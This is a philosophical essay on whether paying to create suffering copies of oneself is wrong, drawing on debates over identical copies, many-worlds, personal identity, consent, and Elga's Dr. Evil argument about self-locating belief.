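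Others may instead question whether running a program is enough for consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, lists Bostrom's divided computer as one. According to the survey, Percy and Gomez-Emilsson call this the slicing problem and illustrate it with a computer that uses water instead of electricity. If the objection succeeds, the question of how to count may arise only for copies with biological brains.

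### A hundred simulations in step

Many people feel that extra copies add little. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai supposes that we all live in a simulation, which 100 computers are running in perfect step without any contact. Their operator is nearly out of money. It can shut down 99 of the computers and keep one running until the end of the universe (option A), or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all (option B). On average one simulation survives either way, so a utilitarian who gives every copy full weight should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too.

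The intuition behind this preference, which Wei Dai calls "identical copy immortality", is that destroying some copies takes little away as long as one lives on. One commenter attributed the preference to risk aversion, but another pointed out that we are risk-averse about money because our first $100 is worth more to us than our last. We would need a similar explanation for copies. Variety might provide one, since a second copy of a book adds less to a library than a different book does.

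Another commenter imagined that someone richer was certain to keep another 50 copies running. It then seemed more reasonable to this commenter to be indifferent between A and B, though either still seemed better than switching off all 100 and spending the money on a good time. If that is right, we may prefer A in the original case mainly because we don't want humanity to disappear, and extra copies may still be worth something.

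These explanations don't carry over well to pain. Suppose the 100 simulations contain nothing but torment, and we have the same two options. Option A now guarantees that the torment continues on one computer, while option B gives a 99% chance of ending it everywhere. Someone who thinks extra copies add nothing should strongly prefer B, while someone who counts every copy should still be indifferent. Neither a taste for variety nor the hope that humanity survives gives us a reason to want one torment to continue, so a person who confidently chose A in the original case may have no firm view here. One commenter did extend the intuition to pain, holding that torturing fifty synchronised copies is no different from torturing one mind, but accepted that the copies would become separate individuals as they diverged.

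In the discussion, Wei Dai asked whether the preference for A comes from belief in Unification or from the separate ethical claim that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one. The payer could use the ethical claim even if Bostrom is right that there are two pains. She would then avoid his argument about temperature readings, because she would agree with him about how many experiences there are, but she would still face the argument about an infinite universe. If a pain doesn't matter when an identical one exists elsewhere, then no new pain matters in such a universe.

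### Is there a definite number of copies?

*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on LessWrong, describes a more radical position called Ignore-Copies. According to this position, the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined, and therefore cannot matter. In principle, a row of falling dominoes can run any program that an electronic computer can. Suppose that one such row is having a conscious experience, and that somebody cuts every domino in half, so that the left halves and the right halves each run the program. It is unclear whether there are now two minds. We could also run the program by hand, with pencil and paper, and it is unclear whether drawing each stroke twice, or using a thicker pencil, would create a second mind.

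Bostrom's divided computer suggests how to answer some of these questions. The halved dominoes make two systems if either half-row could fall without the other, whereas a thicker pencil line does not work as two independent lines. Some cases can also be unclear without every case being unclear. Geographers may disagree about how many hills a ridge has, but nobody doubts that Everest and Kilimanjaro are two mountains. Ten computers in ten buildings look like a clear case too.

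### The conflict with many worlds

The post's main concern is that Ignore-Copies fits badly with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of a measurement's outcomes. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the world, and the experimenter splits along with it. Suppose Alice measures a particle in the state

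√(2/3)|0⟩ + √(1/3)|1⟩

Experiments confirm the Born rule, which gives the probability of each outcome as the square of the number in front of it. Alice should therefore expect 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. But if many worlds is true, one Alice will certainly see 0 and another will certainly see 1. Defenders of many worlds have to explain what the probabilities mean and why they aren't 1/2 each.

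Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll say that probability makes sense in the moment after the measurement, before either Alice knows the result. The two Alices are then in identical conscious states, and each can wonder which branch she is in. Sebens and Carroll argue that the probabilities she assigns should not depend on the state of the rest of her environment, and that only the Born probabilities satisfy this principle. A believer in Ignore-Copies has to reject their starting point, because if the number of identical copies is meaningless, neither Alice can sensibly ask which copy she is.

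David Deutsch lays down rules for rational choice and shows that anyone who follows them will act as if the Born rule gave the probabilities. His derivation doesn't require Alice to be uncertain about anything. The LessWrong post applies his steps to twelve computers that all have the same experience.

In one game, six computers receive a reward *x* and six receive *y*. The game is worth the average, (*x* + *y*)/2, if adding a fixed amount to both rewards adds that amount to the game's value, reversing the sign of both rewards reverses the sign of the value, and swapping the two groups leaves the value unchanged. Playing two such games in a row extends the result to four equal groups. With three equal groups, adding a fourth of the same size whose reward is *V*, the value of the three-group game, should leave the value unchanged. *V* is then a quarter of the sum of the three rewards and *V*,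 so it equals the average of the three rewards.

Suppose that eight computers receive *x* and four receive *y*. In a second game, four of the eight gain an amount *z*, the other four lose *z*, and the remaining computers get nothing. The second game is worth zero to everyone, so it can't change the value of the first. Together, the two games divide the computers into three equal groups with rewards *x* + *z*, *x* − *z* and *y*, which average (2*x* + *y*)/3. If *y* is zero, rewarding eight computers is worth 2*x*/3, while rewarding six is worth *x*/2.

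Under Ignore-Copies, rewarding eight computers is worth the same as rewarding six, if the rewarded computers remain identical. So anyone who accepts Ignore-Copies must reject one of these steps, and it would be strange for them to accept the same step in Deutsch's quantum argument.

This conflict falls short of a contradiction because other derivations of the Born rule avoid it, though the post calls them less satisfying because they assume that branches have probabilities. Someone might also find a derivation that counts only distinct conscious states. The post calls this the most interesting possibility but gives reasons to doubt that it will work. The conflict counts against Ignore-Copies only to the extent that we believe in many worlds, which physicists dispute.

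A commenter raised another problem for anyone who accepts both views. If we fill a computer's memory with quantum noise and run it as a program, every program that fits on the machine runs in some branch. Every experience a program can produce would therefore already exist, and if the number of copies doesn't matter, nothing we do can matter either. The post's author found this convincing and now hopes the two views are not both true.

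### Does working out a pain again do anything?

In Anthony Aguirre's short story *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a djinn wants a human to suffer over and over. The djinn believes that a computation equivalent to a brain is as good as the brain. It begins by simulating the human and the surroundings moment by moment, using the equation that governs how quantum systems change. This is exhausting, so it looks for a shortcut. If it rewrites the human's state as a sum of states with definite energies, each part changes in a simple way, and the djinn can calculate the human's state at any time without working through the moments in between.

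That worries the djinn. If it calculates only one moment in ten, does the human suffer a tenth as much? Would it be enough to calculate a single moment in which the human remembers suffering? Most of the djinn's work was rewriting the state in different terms, which doesn't change it mathematically. So perhaps the suffering existed as soon as the djinn chose the starting state and the equation. Then the djinn accidentally imagines a slightly different state, in which the human is very happy, and wonders whether it has created a great deal of happiness.

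The story casts as much doubt on the first computation as on any repetition. If suffering belongs to the mathematics, then no calculation adds any, not even the first. If it belongs to the physical process of computing, a second process could produce a second pain, as Duplication implies. Neither answer supports a payer who says that the first run hurts someone but later runs add no suffering.

We can reject the djinn's move from simulation to pure mathematics by looking at how the states are produced. In the step-by-step simulation, each state of the simulated brain leads to the next, as in a living brain. The shortcut produces a correct description of the pain at a quarter past three without simulating the states before it. Similarly, an operator who replays the stored states of the payer's copy from that hour may hurt nobody, but running the program again may cause the pain again.

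### Can anyone copy a conscious state?

The dispute assumes that exact duplicates are possible. Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, argues that they are not. A quantum measurement leaves a lasting physical trace, so two histories with different outcomes can never lead to the same physical state. Knight extends this to conscious states with the example of a taxpayer who receives either a cheque or a demand for $1,000, depending on a random quantum error in a government computer. Knight finds it hard to imagine the two possible lives ever arriving at exactly the same conscious state.

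If each conscious state has only one possible past, a newly made copy cannot be in the same state as the original, because it has not lived through that past. Knight infers that nobody can duplicate or upload a mind. He also concludes that no digital computer can be conscious, since we can always run the same program again.

The weakest premise is that experience keeps a record of the past just as matter does. People forget things, so a woman who saw an A flash on a screen might later feel exactly as she would have felt had she seen a B, even if some trace of the A remains in her atoms. Knight concedes that he has not shown that this would violate physics. He accepts that a conscious state might lack a unique past over a second or two, and for longer periods he relies largely on how hard such a case is to imagine.

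In a later paper, *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, Knight (2020) argues from special relativity that a contradiction follows if one conscious state exists in two places and the copies then diverge through random quantum events. But he defines a conscious state so that only one person can have it. Duplication requires only two experiences that feel alike, and a definition can't show that such experiences are impossible.

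Even if Knight is right, a biological replica of the payer might be a different person who feels pain. His argument is mainly about whether such a replica could be her, though he also thinks it unlikely that it would be conscious. She would have a complete excuse only if her copies were digital and his whole theorem held. In that case, she could not also appeal to Unification, because there would be no exact duplicates for it to apply to.

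### What Unification would excuse

Even if Unification is true, it doesn't make the copying offer harmless. The copies are in pain during the hour the original spends collecting her money, so their experience doesn't match hers. In the uninformed version, they share an experience while reading the offer, but the pain comes after their experiences diverge. Unification can therefore at most make the copies' pains count as one, and the offer still adds at least one hour of agony unless the same pain already exists elsewhere.

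Under Unification, the ten copies' suffering would count as a single hour only if the copies stayed identical to one another for the whole hour. Simulations could do this by running the same deterministic program with the same inputs, but biological copies in separate rooms would almost immediately begin to see and hear slightly different things. If the copies stayed identical for ten minutes and then diverged, the first ten minutes would count once and the other fifty would count ten times, for a total of eight and a half hours.

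| What the ten copies go through | Hours of pain added under Duplication | Hours of pain added under Unification |
|---|---|---|
| Different experiences from the start | 10 | 10 |
| The same experience for ten minutes, then different ones | 10 | 8.5 |
| The same experience for the whole hour | 10 | 1 |
| The same experience as an hour of pain that already exists | 10 | 0 |

The difference between ten hours and one can change a utilitarian's answer. Suppose again that the $1,000 would otherwise go to waste, and that the payer will give her $900 gain to a hospital. Under Duplication, she should accept only if the hospital can prevent an hour of equally severe pain for less than $90. Under Unification, she should accept if it can do so for less than $900. If preventing an hour cost $100, she should therefore refuse under Duplication but accept under Unification. A contractualist's answer would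 not change, because it doesn't depend on the number of copies.

Unification would support the payer's case more if the copies were long-lived. The copies might have identical experiences while they suffered inside the machine, but once released into the same world they would live in different places and meet different people. Their suffering would then count only once, while the fifty good years that followed would count separately for each of the ten copies.

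The last row of the table is the only one in which the payer does no harm, and it describes unusual cases. A patient might pay for an exact simulation of an hour of pain she is already going through, or an operator might rerun yesterday's ten copies from the same record with the same inputs. Under Unification, the second run would add no suffering. But if the payer accepted the offer again and the machine made a new record of her, the new copies would remember the first occasion, so they would not be exact duplicates of the old ones.

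A payer who is unsure which view is right can weight each by its probability. If she gives Unification a one-in-five chance of being right and her copies remain exact duplicates throughout, she should expect to add 8.2 hours of pain, not much less than the ten she would expect if she were sure Unification was false.

If the universe is infinite, every possible hour of agony already exists, and the last row applies to her copies too. But it would apply equally to anyone else she chose to hurt, so if it excuses her for paying to torment ten copies of herself, it also excuses her for torturing her neighbour.

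## Is a copy's suffering mine to accept?

People may accept pain for themselves that they may not impose on anyone else. A runner can decide to finish a marathon on a broken toe, but she can't force a stranger to do it. Someone who pays to create suffering copies of herself might therefore defend the choice by claiming that the copies are her, so their pain is hers to accept.

The defence that the copies are the agent herself makes the offer a worse bargain. The offer looks attractive to a self-interested agent because ten other people will feel the pain, but if they are other people, she needs their agreement as well as her own. If they are her, she may be able to agree for them, but she is selling ten hours of her own severe pain for $90 an hour.

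### Whose pain should she fear?

Philosophers use "fission" for cases in which one person appears to become two. *Reasons and Persons* made these cases famous. One question they raise, according to *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, is what it is practically rational to do when you are about to split.

Suppose a machine will make a single copy of a woman. She and the copy will both go on to live ordinary lives, but one of them will first spend an hour in severe pain. She plans to take a $5,000 holiday before she is copied, and she would ordinarily give up all of it to avoid such an hour. If she cares only about herself, how much of it should she give up here to prevent the pain?

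According to bodily theories, a person lasts as long as her living body or enough of her brain does. The copy is made of new matter, so on these theories it is somebody else. The forum post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* applies a similar idea to consciousness, claiming that a copy has its own separate experience from the moment it exists and makes no difference to whether the original survives. On this view, the woman should give up the whole holiday if the original will suffer, but none of it if the copy will.

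Otsuka (2017), in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, reaches the same verdict about the copy but treats fission differently. Otsuka thinks it is rational to anticipate the experiences of someone who results from fission, but not those of a replica. The copies in the copying offer are replicas because the machine builds them from a record.

On psychological theories, a person continues through overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. Such chains connect the woman to both successors, but one person can't be identical to two. Some theorists therefore add that psychological continuity preserves a person only when it doesn't branch. This implies that the woman ceases to exist at the fork, so the later pain isn't hers, whichever successor feels it. She would pay a great deal to prevent the fork but nothing to prevent the pain. Strangely, she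 would survive if the machine broke down and produced only one successor.

Others avoid this result by saying that two people shared one body until the fork. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, defends this "multiple occupancy" view, which he attributes to Lewis and Robinson, against Jacob Ross's charge that fission can't be reconciled with everyday ethical thinking. On this view, two people enjoy the holiday but only one will suffer. If their interests count equally, they should give up half the holiday. The view also implies, oddly, that a headache before the fork hurts two people, though only one would have had it if the machine had never run.

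Parfit thought the argument about identity was a distraction. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, quotes his answer to people who regard division as death: "Two does not equal zero." On Parfit's view, a person who divides is neither of the two people who result, but she is psychologically continuous with both, and that continuity is what matters. She should therefore fear the pain whichever of them feels it. *What counts as death* takes a similar view. Its author would care about his copies as he does about his future selves, and in that sense he would be all of them, though in another sense he is no more his copies than he is his future selves.

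This still leaves open how much weight each successor should get. *Fissioning in Prospect and Retrospect* (2010) considers a fork in which one successor flourishes and the other has a mildly unpleasant time. It argues that there is no risk, because there is no soul that might go one way or the other. The person will certainly have both futures and should identify fully with each. For severe pain, this view would justify giving up the whole holiday. Others treat a fork as an even chance of becoming either successor, which would justify giving up only half.

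*The Iless Eye*, a post on LessWrong, begins with the second assumption, that after one copying you have a 50% chance of finding yourself the original. A commenter disagreed, expecting to be the original and also to be the copy, each with certainty, since both would remember having expected it. The post concludes that such questions needn't have a unique answer, because we evolved to anticipate experiences in lives that don't branch.

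| View | Amount she gives up if the original will suffer | Amount she gives up if the copy will suffer |
|---|---|---|
| A person is her body | $5,000 | $0 |
| A person is a psychological chain that doesn't branch | $0, but she fears the fork | $0, but she fears the fork |
| Two people share the body before the fork | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| What matters is psychological continuity, with full weight for each successor | $5,000 | $5,000 |
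| What matters is psychological continuity, with the weight divided | $2,500 | $2,500 |

If she gives each successor full weight, she should refuse the standard offer of $900 for ten copies' pain, because she prices ten such hours at $50,000. If she instead divides the weight equally among all eleven, the offer looks even worse, because ten elevenths of her future would be an hour of agony followed by nothing, and only one eleventh would be the life that includes the money. She would then presumably refuse even if the copies felt no pain.

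That last result depends on treating the end of a short-lived copy as a full death. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It describes Shriya, a conscious AI person who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a backup made five months earlier. The new Shriya has to retake her knitting course. The post raises the possibility that this is more like amnesia than death, and that death comes in degrees. If so, a copy that ends after an hour loses about an hour, provided the original carries on.

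The pain is harder to dismiss in this way. A patient who will be awake and in agony during an operation has good reason to dread it, even if a drug will make her forget it afterwards. Someone who holds a bodily theory can agree, since the pain will occur in the patient's own body, and still deny that a person should dread what happens to her copy. The example therefore can't show that the copies' pain is hers, but it does show that their having no later life wouldn't make their pain matter less to her.

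Kent warns against assuming that the philosophical arguments have settled the question, and compares it to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, a thoughtful person could have concluded that in some societies being a child's father meant only acting as one and being treated as one. The discovery of DNA then revealed a further fact that many people care about. Science might likewise find a fact that ties a person to just one of her successors.

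If a self-interested payer thinks there is a 2% chance that the copies' pain matters to her as her own would, the expected cost of ten hours of it is roughly 2% of $50,000, or $1,000, which is more than the $900 she would gain. Someone who would accept an hour of severe pain for $500 could take the offer if she put the chance below 18%. So paying is prudent only for someone who is fairly confident that the copies are strangers, or who puts an unusually low price on pain.

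### A coin flip or a fork

Suppose the woman has to choose between two machines. One flips a coin and tortures her for an hour if it lands heads. The other makes a copy of her and tortures one of the two resulting people for an hour. If she divides her concern equally between her successors, she should regard these as the same gamble. Her only reason to choose the coin might be that she doesn't want another person to know her secrets and have access to her bank account.

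An evolutionary argument favours copying oneself even if one copy will be tortured. In a society where copying was common, people who wanted to be copied would leave more copies than people who didn't. The desire would spread, much as genes that promote reproduction do, until it outweighed people's concern about how their copies lived. They would rather become two people, one of them tortured, than remain one person with a small chance of being tortured. They would also work as hard to make a copy as people now work to avoid dying.

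Even if this prediction is right, those people wouldn't necessarily be choosing well. Evolution selects for preferences that spread, whether or not they are good for the people who have them. Most people already act against what evolution selects for when they use birth control. A man who stops at two children when he could have had hundreds hasn't necessarily misjudged his own interests.

A defender of the argument can reply that there are only facts about what each person feels and remembers at each moment, and none about what the woman should expect. The best we can do, then, is predict what people will prefer. But if no fact determines whether she should dread the copy's pain, the success of people who don't dread it doesn't determine it either.

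Another reason to prefer the fork is that it works as insurance. Someone who expects to wake up as both successors might agree to be copied before a dangerous journey, because she would then be gone only if both died. This reasoning doesn't extend from survival to pain, because one survivor may be enough for her to survive, but one successor's comfort does nothing for the other.

The two machines also differ for an impartial agent, because the coin produces half an hour of torture on average, while the fork always produces an hour. Her only possible reason to prefer the fork is that it also creates another person with a life ahead of her.

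### Does she care how many copies suffer?

Kent's paper is mainly about good lives. He imagines Alice, who is 21 and dying of a disease that has left her brain intact. Researchers can scan her brain and run the rest of her life as a simulation, isolated from the outside world. They can run exactly the same life N times, or one life for each of N different people who are also dying. Kent assumes that the simulations are conscious and that each continues the life of the person scanned.

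Kent describes two intuitions about the repeated lives. "Replication inferiority" is the view that repeating Alice's life is worth less than running N different lives. "Replication futility" is the stronger view that the repeats are worth nothing. He is drawn to at least the weaker view. He says he would be happy to be promised an extra year of simulated life, but his gratitude for a promise to replicate exactly the same year elsewhere would be "at best muted".

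Kent admits that the usual explanation of diminishing value doesn't apply. We value the eleventh orange less than the first because we get tired of oranges, but nobody meets enough Alices to get tired of them, and no Alice remembers the others. Parfit mentions that division would double the years a person has left to live, which might make it better than ordinary survival, yet he concludes that it is about as good. Kent points out that Parfit never explains why the extra years should count for so little, and takes this as a sign that Parfit leaned towards replication futility.

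If a self-interested agent should be only faintly grateful for repeated good years, perhaps she should be only faintly afraid of repeated pain. However, Kent's reasons for favouring variety don't transfer well to pain. He finds a universe with a billion different people more interesting than one with a billion Alices but, as with Wei Dai's simulations, that preference doesn't carry over to pain. He also suggests that it might seem unfair to give Alice N lives while other people get none, but fairness also counts against giving one person all the pain.

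Kent also argues that small differences shouldn't matter much. If repeating a life exactly adds no value, then repeating it with one pixel of the visual field briefly changed in shade should add almost none. This could help the payer's case more than Unification does, because ten copies' pains might count for little more than one copy's even after their experiences diverged, as long as those experiences stayed similar.

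He is aware that anyone who discounts similar lives has to say how similar they must be, and that the answer might reduce the value of people who already exist. That seems a real danger with pain. Two strangers with kidney stones may feel very similar pain, and a doctor who treated only one of them for that reason would be making a terrible mistake.

Nunik posed a related question on the Effective Altruism Forum. You can be teleported to an isolated planet and cloned nine times. For fifty years, S of the ten people will suffer as badly as you ever have, while the others will be as happy as you have ever been. All ten will then painlessly cease to exist. If you decline, you will painlessly cease to exist now. What is the largest S you would accept?

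Suppose a year of that suffering is *k* times as bad as a year of that happiness is good. The total is positive when

10 − S > *k*S, or S < 10/(1 + *k*)

If *k* is 1, you should accept up to four sufferers and be indifferent at five. If *k* is 4, you should accept one and be indifferent at two. Giving each copy a tenth of full weight doesn't change these answers, because it shrinks the gains and losses equally. Nunik also asks about a planet with a thousand or a million of you, where the acceptable proportion of sufferers would be the same. We therefore learn more from someone's answer about how she compares suffering with happiness than about her theory of identity. Someone who only wants somebody to carry on happily for her is an exception, since she could accept 999,999 sufferers in a million.

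The one commenter who replied chose ten. This person had experienced severe nerve pain but valued being sentient above everything else, and would have accepted fifty years of pure misery. One answer doesn't show that the preference is common. The preference also wouldn't give her a reason to take the copying offer unless she valued additional sentient copies for their own sake, because if she refused, she would be $900 worse off but would still exist.

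### Gambling with oneself

Suppose that pressing a button will turn Sam into two people who are identical at that moment. One, Sam-X, will suffer a penalty P, and the other, Sam-Y, will receive a benefit B. If P is the loss of a million dollars and B is a gain of one dollar, pressing the button is foolish, but is it wrong?

A defender can say that Sam is gambling only with herself. Adults may bet their savings or climb dangerous mountains, and two people could presumably agree to press a button that would penalise one of them and reward the other. This defence relies on the principle that nobody has a right to interfere with what a person does if it affects no one else.

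Taken to its limit, the principle would let someone make a thousand copies of herself, set them to work for twenty years in a miserable toothpick mine, and sell the toothpicks for a dollar. Her choice would be irrational, but it would be nobody else's business. That is hard to believe, and the obvious explanation is that the thousand copies are other people. Sam-X is being hurt while Sam-Y is not, so they will soon have different thoughts and wishes, and Sam-X will probably be furious about what Sam did.

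The defender has a good reply. Suppose a woman agrees to be tortured tomorrow in return for the release of someone she loves. Once the torture starts, she will probably wish she hadn't agreed. If changing one's mind later were enough to make a decision wrong, nobody could permissibly do anything they would come to regret.

But the woman who makes that bargain knows that she herself will be tortured, whereas Sam can press the button while picturing herself as Sam-Y. One proposed test is that a person who starts the torture must understand that she personally will gain nothing from it. Under this test, Sam may decide to be tortured and then fork, but may not fork so that one successor suffers while the other profits. The copying offer fails the test because the payer expects to collect the money.

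If Parfit is right, whether Sam-X is "really" Sam may be an empty question, which we could settle only by choosing how to use the name. In a discussion of his paper *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley expresses some sympathy for the argument that moral obligations can't depend on the answer to an empty question, though his own case doesn't rely on it. The argument is aimed at a family of views about which people our choices can harm, but its premise would also stop Sam from defending herself just by saying that Sam-X is her. She would need to point to something about their relationship that makes her agreement binding on Sam-X.

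It is also doubtful that the copying offer is a gamble. If a person is her body, the copies never had any chance of getting the $900, and the pain she accepts is other people's. If she fully identifies with every successor, there is no gamble either, since she knows what will happen to all of them. The offer resembles a gamble only if she could turn out to be any of the eleven, in which case she has a ten-in-eleven chance of losing.

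In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that great imprudence is morally wrong, because we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. So a payer who relies on Parfit to show that she survives as her copies can't assume he would think it permissible to torture them.

### When the copy withdraws its consent

John Locke thought a person could justly be punished only for actions he remembered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains. Locke asked how punishing someone for actions he couldn't remember would differ from his "being created miserable."

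In the informed version, the copy remembers making the agreement, so by Locke's standard the agreement is its own. This distinguishes the copy from Shiffrin's islander. In the uninformed version, the copies remember no agreement and will suffer no matter what they choose, so Locke's phrase describes them exactly.

*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* suggests that the force of a promise may also depend on how much has changed. Shriya is restored from a backup made in March, so she doesn't remember promising in July to give lectures in China, and she dreads the trip. The post suggests that perhaps she should go if the backup was five months old, but maybe not if it was five years old, and presumably not if it came from her childhood. The post also gives her an argument against being punished for crimes committed in July, which is that a duplicate who had begun living its own life in March would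 not have been criminally responsible for what the other branch did afterwards.

A copy made one second after the payer signs is about as closely connected to her as anyone could be, so if signing can bind a successor, it should bind this one. But the contract could only give the operator permission to begin, or it could also take away the copy's right to make the operator stop.

Volunteers in medical research can normally leave a study even though they agreed to take part. A surgeon may sometimes continue when a patient changes her mind halfway through an operation, because stopping would injure her. The copy's situation is much more like the volunteer's, since stopping would spare it pain and do it no harm.

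Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged for release. They were right to obey because they were protecting him from the Sirens. The payer might similarly argue that pain distorts judgement, and that her calm decision deserves more respect than what the copy screams an hour later. But the copy who begs for release understands its interests perfectly well, and ignoring it protects the deal, not the copy.

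An operator who gave the copies no way to object would only be hiding their refusal. Courts don't enforce slavery contracts, even ones signed freely, partly because people shouldn't be able to give up every later chance to say no. A payer who relies on consent to justify the suffering should therefore insist that each copy have a button that stops the pain.

In a thought experiment from the comments on *The Iless Eye*, you will be copied, and copy A will get a button. If A pushes it, A will be tortured; otherwise, copy B will be tortured for longer. Before the copying, you would want A to push the button, because that means less torture in total. Once A exists, it will probably refuse. The commenter argued that an ideally rational A would still push it, since refusing would go against what A wanted before the copying. That requires A to care about B's pain as much as its own, and another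 commenter pointed out that human minds aren't built this way. Many of our preferences concern our own future experience, so each copy inherits these preferences but applies them to itself.

A self-interested payer therefore creates self-interested copies, who don't want to suffer so that someone else can have $900. If she were impartial and meant to spend the money on relieving a hundred hours of pain in a hospital, her copies would care about the patients as much as she did, and some of them might not press the button. Consent is thus more believable when the payer acts for other people than for herself.

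The timing of the gain also matters. In the standard offer, the original collects the money after the fork, so the copies never share in it. Suppose instead that the original received the $1,000 a year early, spent it on a long holiday, and was copied afterwards. Each copy would remember the holiday and could not honestly complain that it had got nothing from the deal. But it could still object that the holiday was not worth the suffering, and we don't accept torture as a way of collecting a debt, even from someone who has already enjoyed the benefit.

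### A rule written for chatbots

Ethicists have recently proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" for digital duplicates, meaning partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. Examples include a chatbot based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who agreed to its creation, and AI versions of actors. The principle says that creating and using a duplicate is permissible if these conditions hold:

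1. The person copied gives informed consent to the duplicate's creation and ongoing use.
2. The duplicate has at least some minimal positive value.
3. People who interact with it know that it is a duplicate.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce harms and risks.
5. Nothing about the situation requires the real person to be present.

The conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a duplicate that breaks one of them may still be permissible. In the informed version, the payer has consented, nobody is deceived, and no one expects to be dealing with the original. Her $900 might count as a minimal positive value, although we must be able to endorse the value from an objective standpoint.

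Whether the offer meets the fourth condition depends on whose harms count. The principle's defenders worry about harms to the person copied or to third parties, such as identity theft, deception, damaged reputations and loss of trust. They don't consider harms to the duplicate itself, which is reasonable for a chatbot that feels nothing. They even remark that a biological duplicate would be easier to control than a digital one, because someone could lock it in a cell or, in an extreme case, kill it. If the copies' pain doesn't count, the offer could meet the condition. If it does count, the operator would have to reduce it, but the offer specifies a full hour.

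The defenders also suggest that the principle might need little change for more complete duplicates, but this seems wrong if a duplicate can suffer. Under the first condition, the person copied can withdraw her consent at any time, and must consent again if the planned use changes. She has these protections because she has a legitimate interest in what others do with her likeness. A conscious copy has a much more direct interest in what they do to its body or mind, so it should have at least the same right to withdraw. The operator would then have to ask each of the ten copies again after the fork, before the pain began, and a copy that cared only about itself would have no reason to agree.

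## Should someone who creates copies suspect that they are one?

A self-interested person who regards her copies as strangers has no obvious reason to refuse the offer, unless she might be a copy herself. If a machine makes ten copies who remember her life and read the same contract, ten of the eleven people reading it are about to suffer. This may seem to imply that anyone who pays for suffering copies is probably one of them.

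### Dr. Evil's letter

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes Dr. Evil, who plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb launched from his impregnable battlestation on the moon. A group called the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter saying that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the letter. If Dup does what would amount to surrendering within the next ten minutes, the group will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the group never sends false or misleading messages. Elga asks whether Dr. Evil should surrender.

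Elga thinks that once Dr. Evil has read the letter, he should consider himself exactly as likely to be Dup as to be Dr. Evil. He can't dismiss the threat by reasoning that he knows who he is, that nobody can reach him, and that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates, because Dup has the same apparent memories and would reach the same conclusion just as confidently. Dr. Evil should surrender, because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

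Elga argues that Dr. Evil's memories of an evil childhood don't help him work out whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because Dup has them too. Elga compares this to the case of O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't infer the time from this, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

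Elga's indifference principle requires equal credence, or degree of belief, only between situations that belong to the same world and feel exactly alike from the inside. The mere possibility of a brain in a vat with experiences just like yours therefore doesn't require you to think you are as likely to be that brain as to be an ordinary person, because you have no reason to believe the brain exists. Dr. Evil does have reason to believe that Dup exists. In the uninformed version of the copying offer, a payer who is sure that all ten copies exist should be about 91% (10/11) confident that she is one of them.

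The payer may object that copies exist only if the original pays, so if her own signature creates them, she must be the original. Elga discusses a similar objection. Suppose Dr. Evil fills his battlestation with brains in vats that match his own state. His only reason to believe in the brains is that he remembers making them, so if he trusts that memory, it seems he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga replies that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil made the brains, but not that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil. Likewise, the payer can learn from the contract what the original's signature does, but not whether she is the original.

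### Why exactly half?

Dr. Evil could be unsure who he is without being exactly 50% sure. To defend the exact figure, Elga tells a series of stories about a man called Al. In the simplest, researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and both men wake in the same subjective state. In the next, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but they duplicate Al whichever way it lands. Since the coin has nothing to do with the duplication, it shouldn't change Al's opinion about who he is. Elga then makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

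* He should give heads a probability of 10%.
* Supposing that he is Al, he should still give heads 10%.
* Supposing that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, he should still give heads 10%.

The last two claims make "heads and I am Al" one ninth as likely as "tails and I am Al", and also one ninth as likely as "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and they share the 90% that tails deserves. The rest follows by arithmetic:

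| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Elga supports the last claim in the list, the controversial one, by changing the story so that only one man wakes. The researchers toss a coin that is more likely to land tails. If it lands heads, they let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. According to Elga, he has learned nothing about the coin, since someone with exactly these memories was certain to wake either way. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would have to conclude that the coin had landed heads despite the odds. Al could predict before going to sleep that whoever woke and trusted those memories would reach this conclusion, even though that person would probably be the duplicate.

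Some readers may doubt that waking alone is the same as waking alongside a duplicate and then learning the disputed fact. Elga addresses this doubt with a version in which both men wake and the researchers put one into a coma five minutes later. Anyone still awake after five minutes has learned that fact. Shortening the delay to zero shouldn't change what he ought to believe.

### Ignorance without a number

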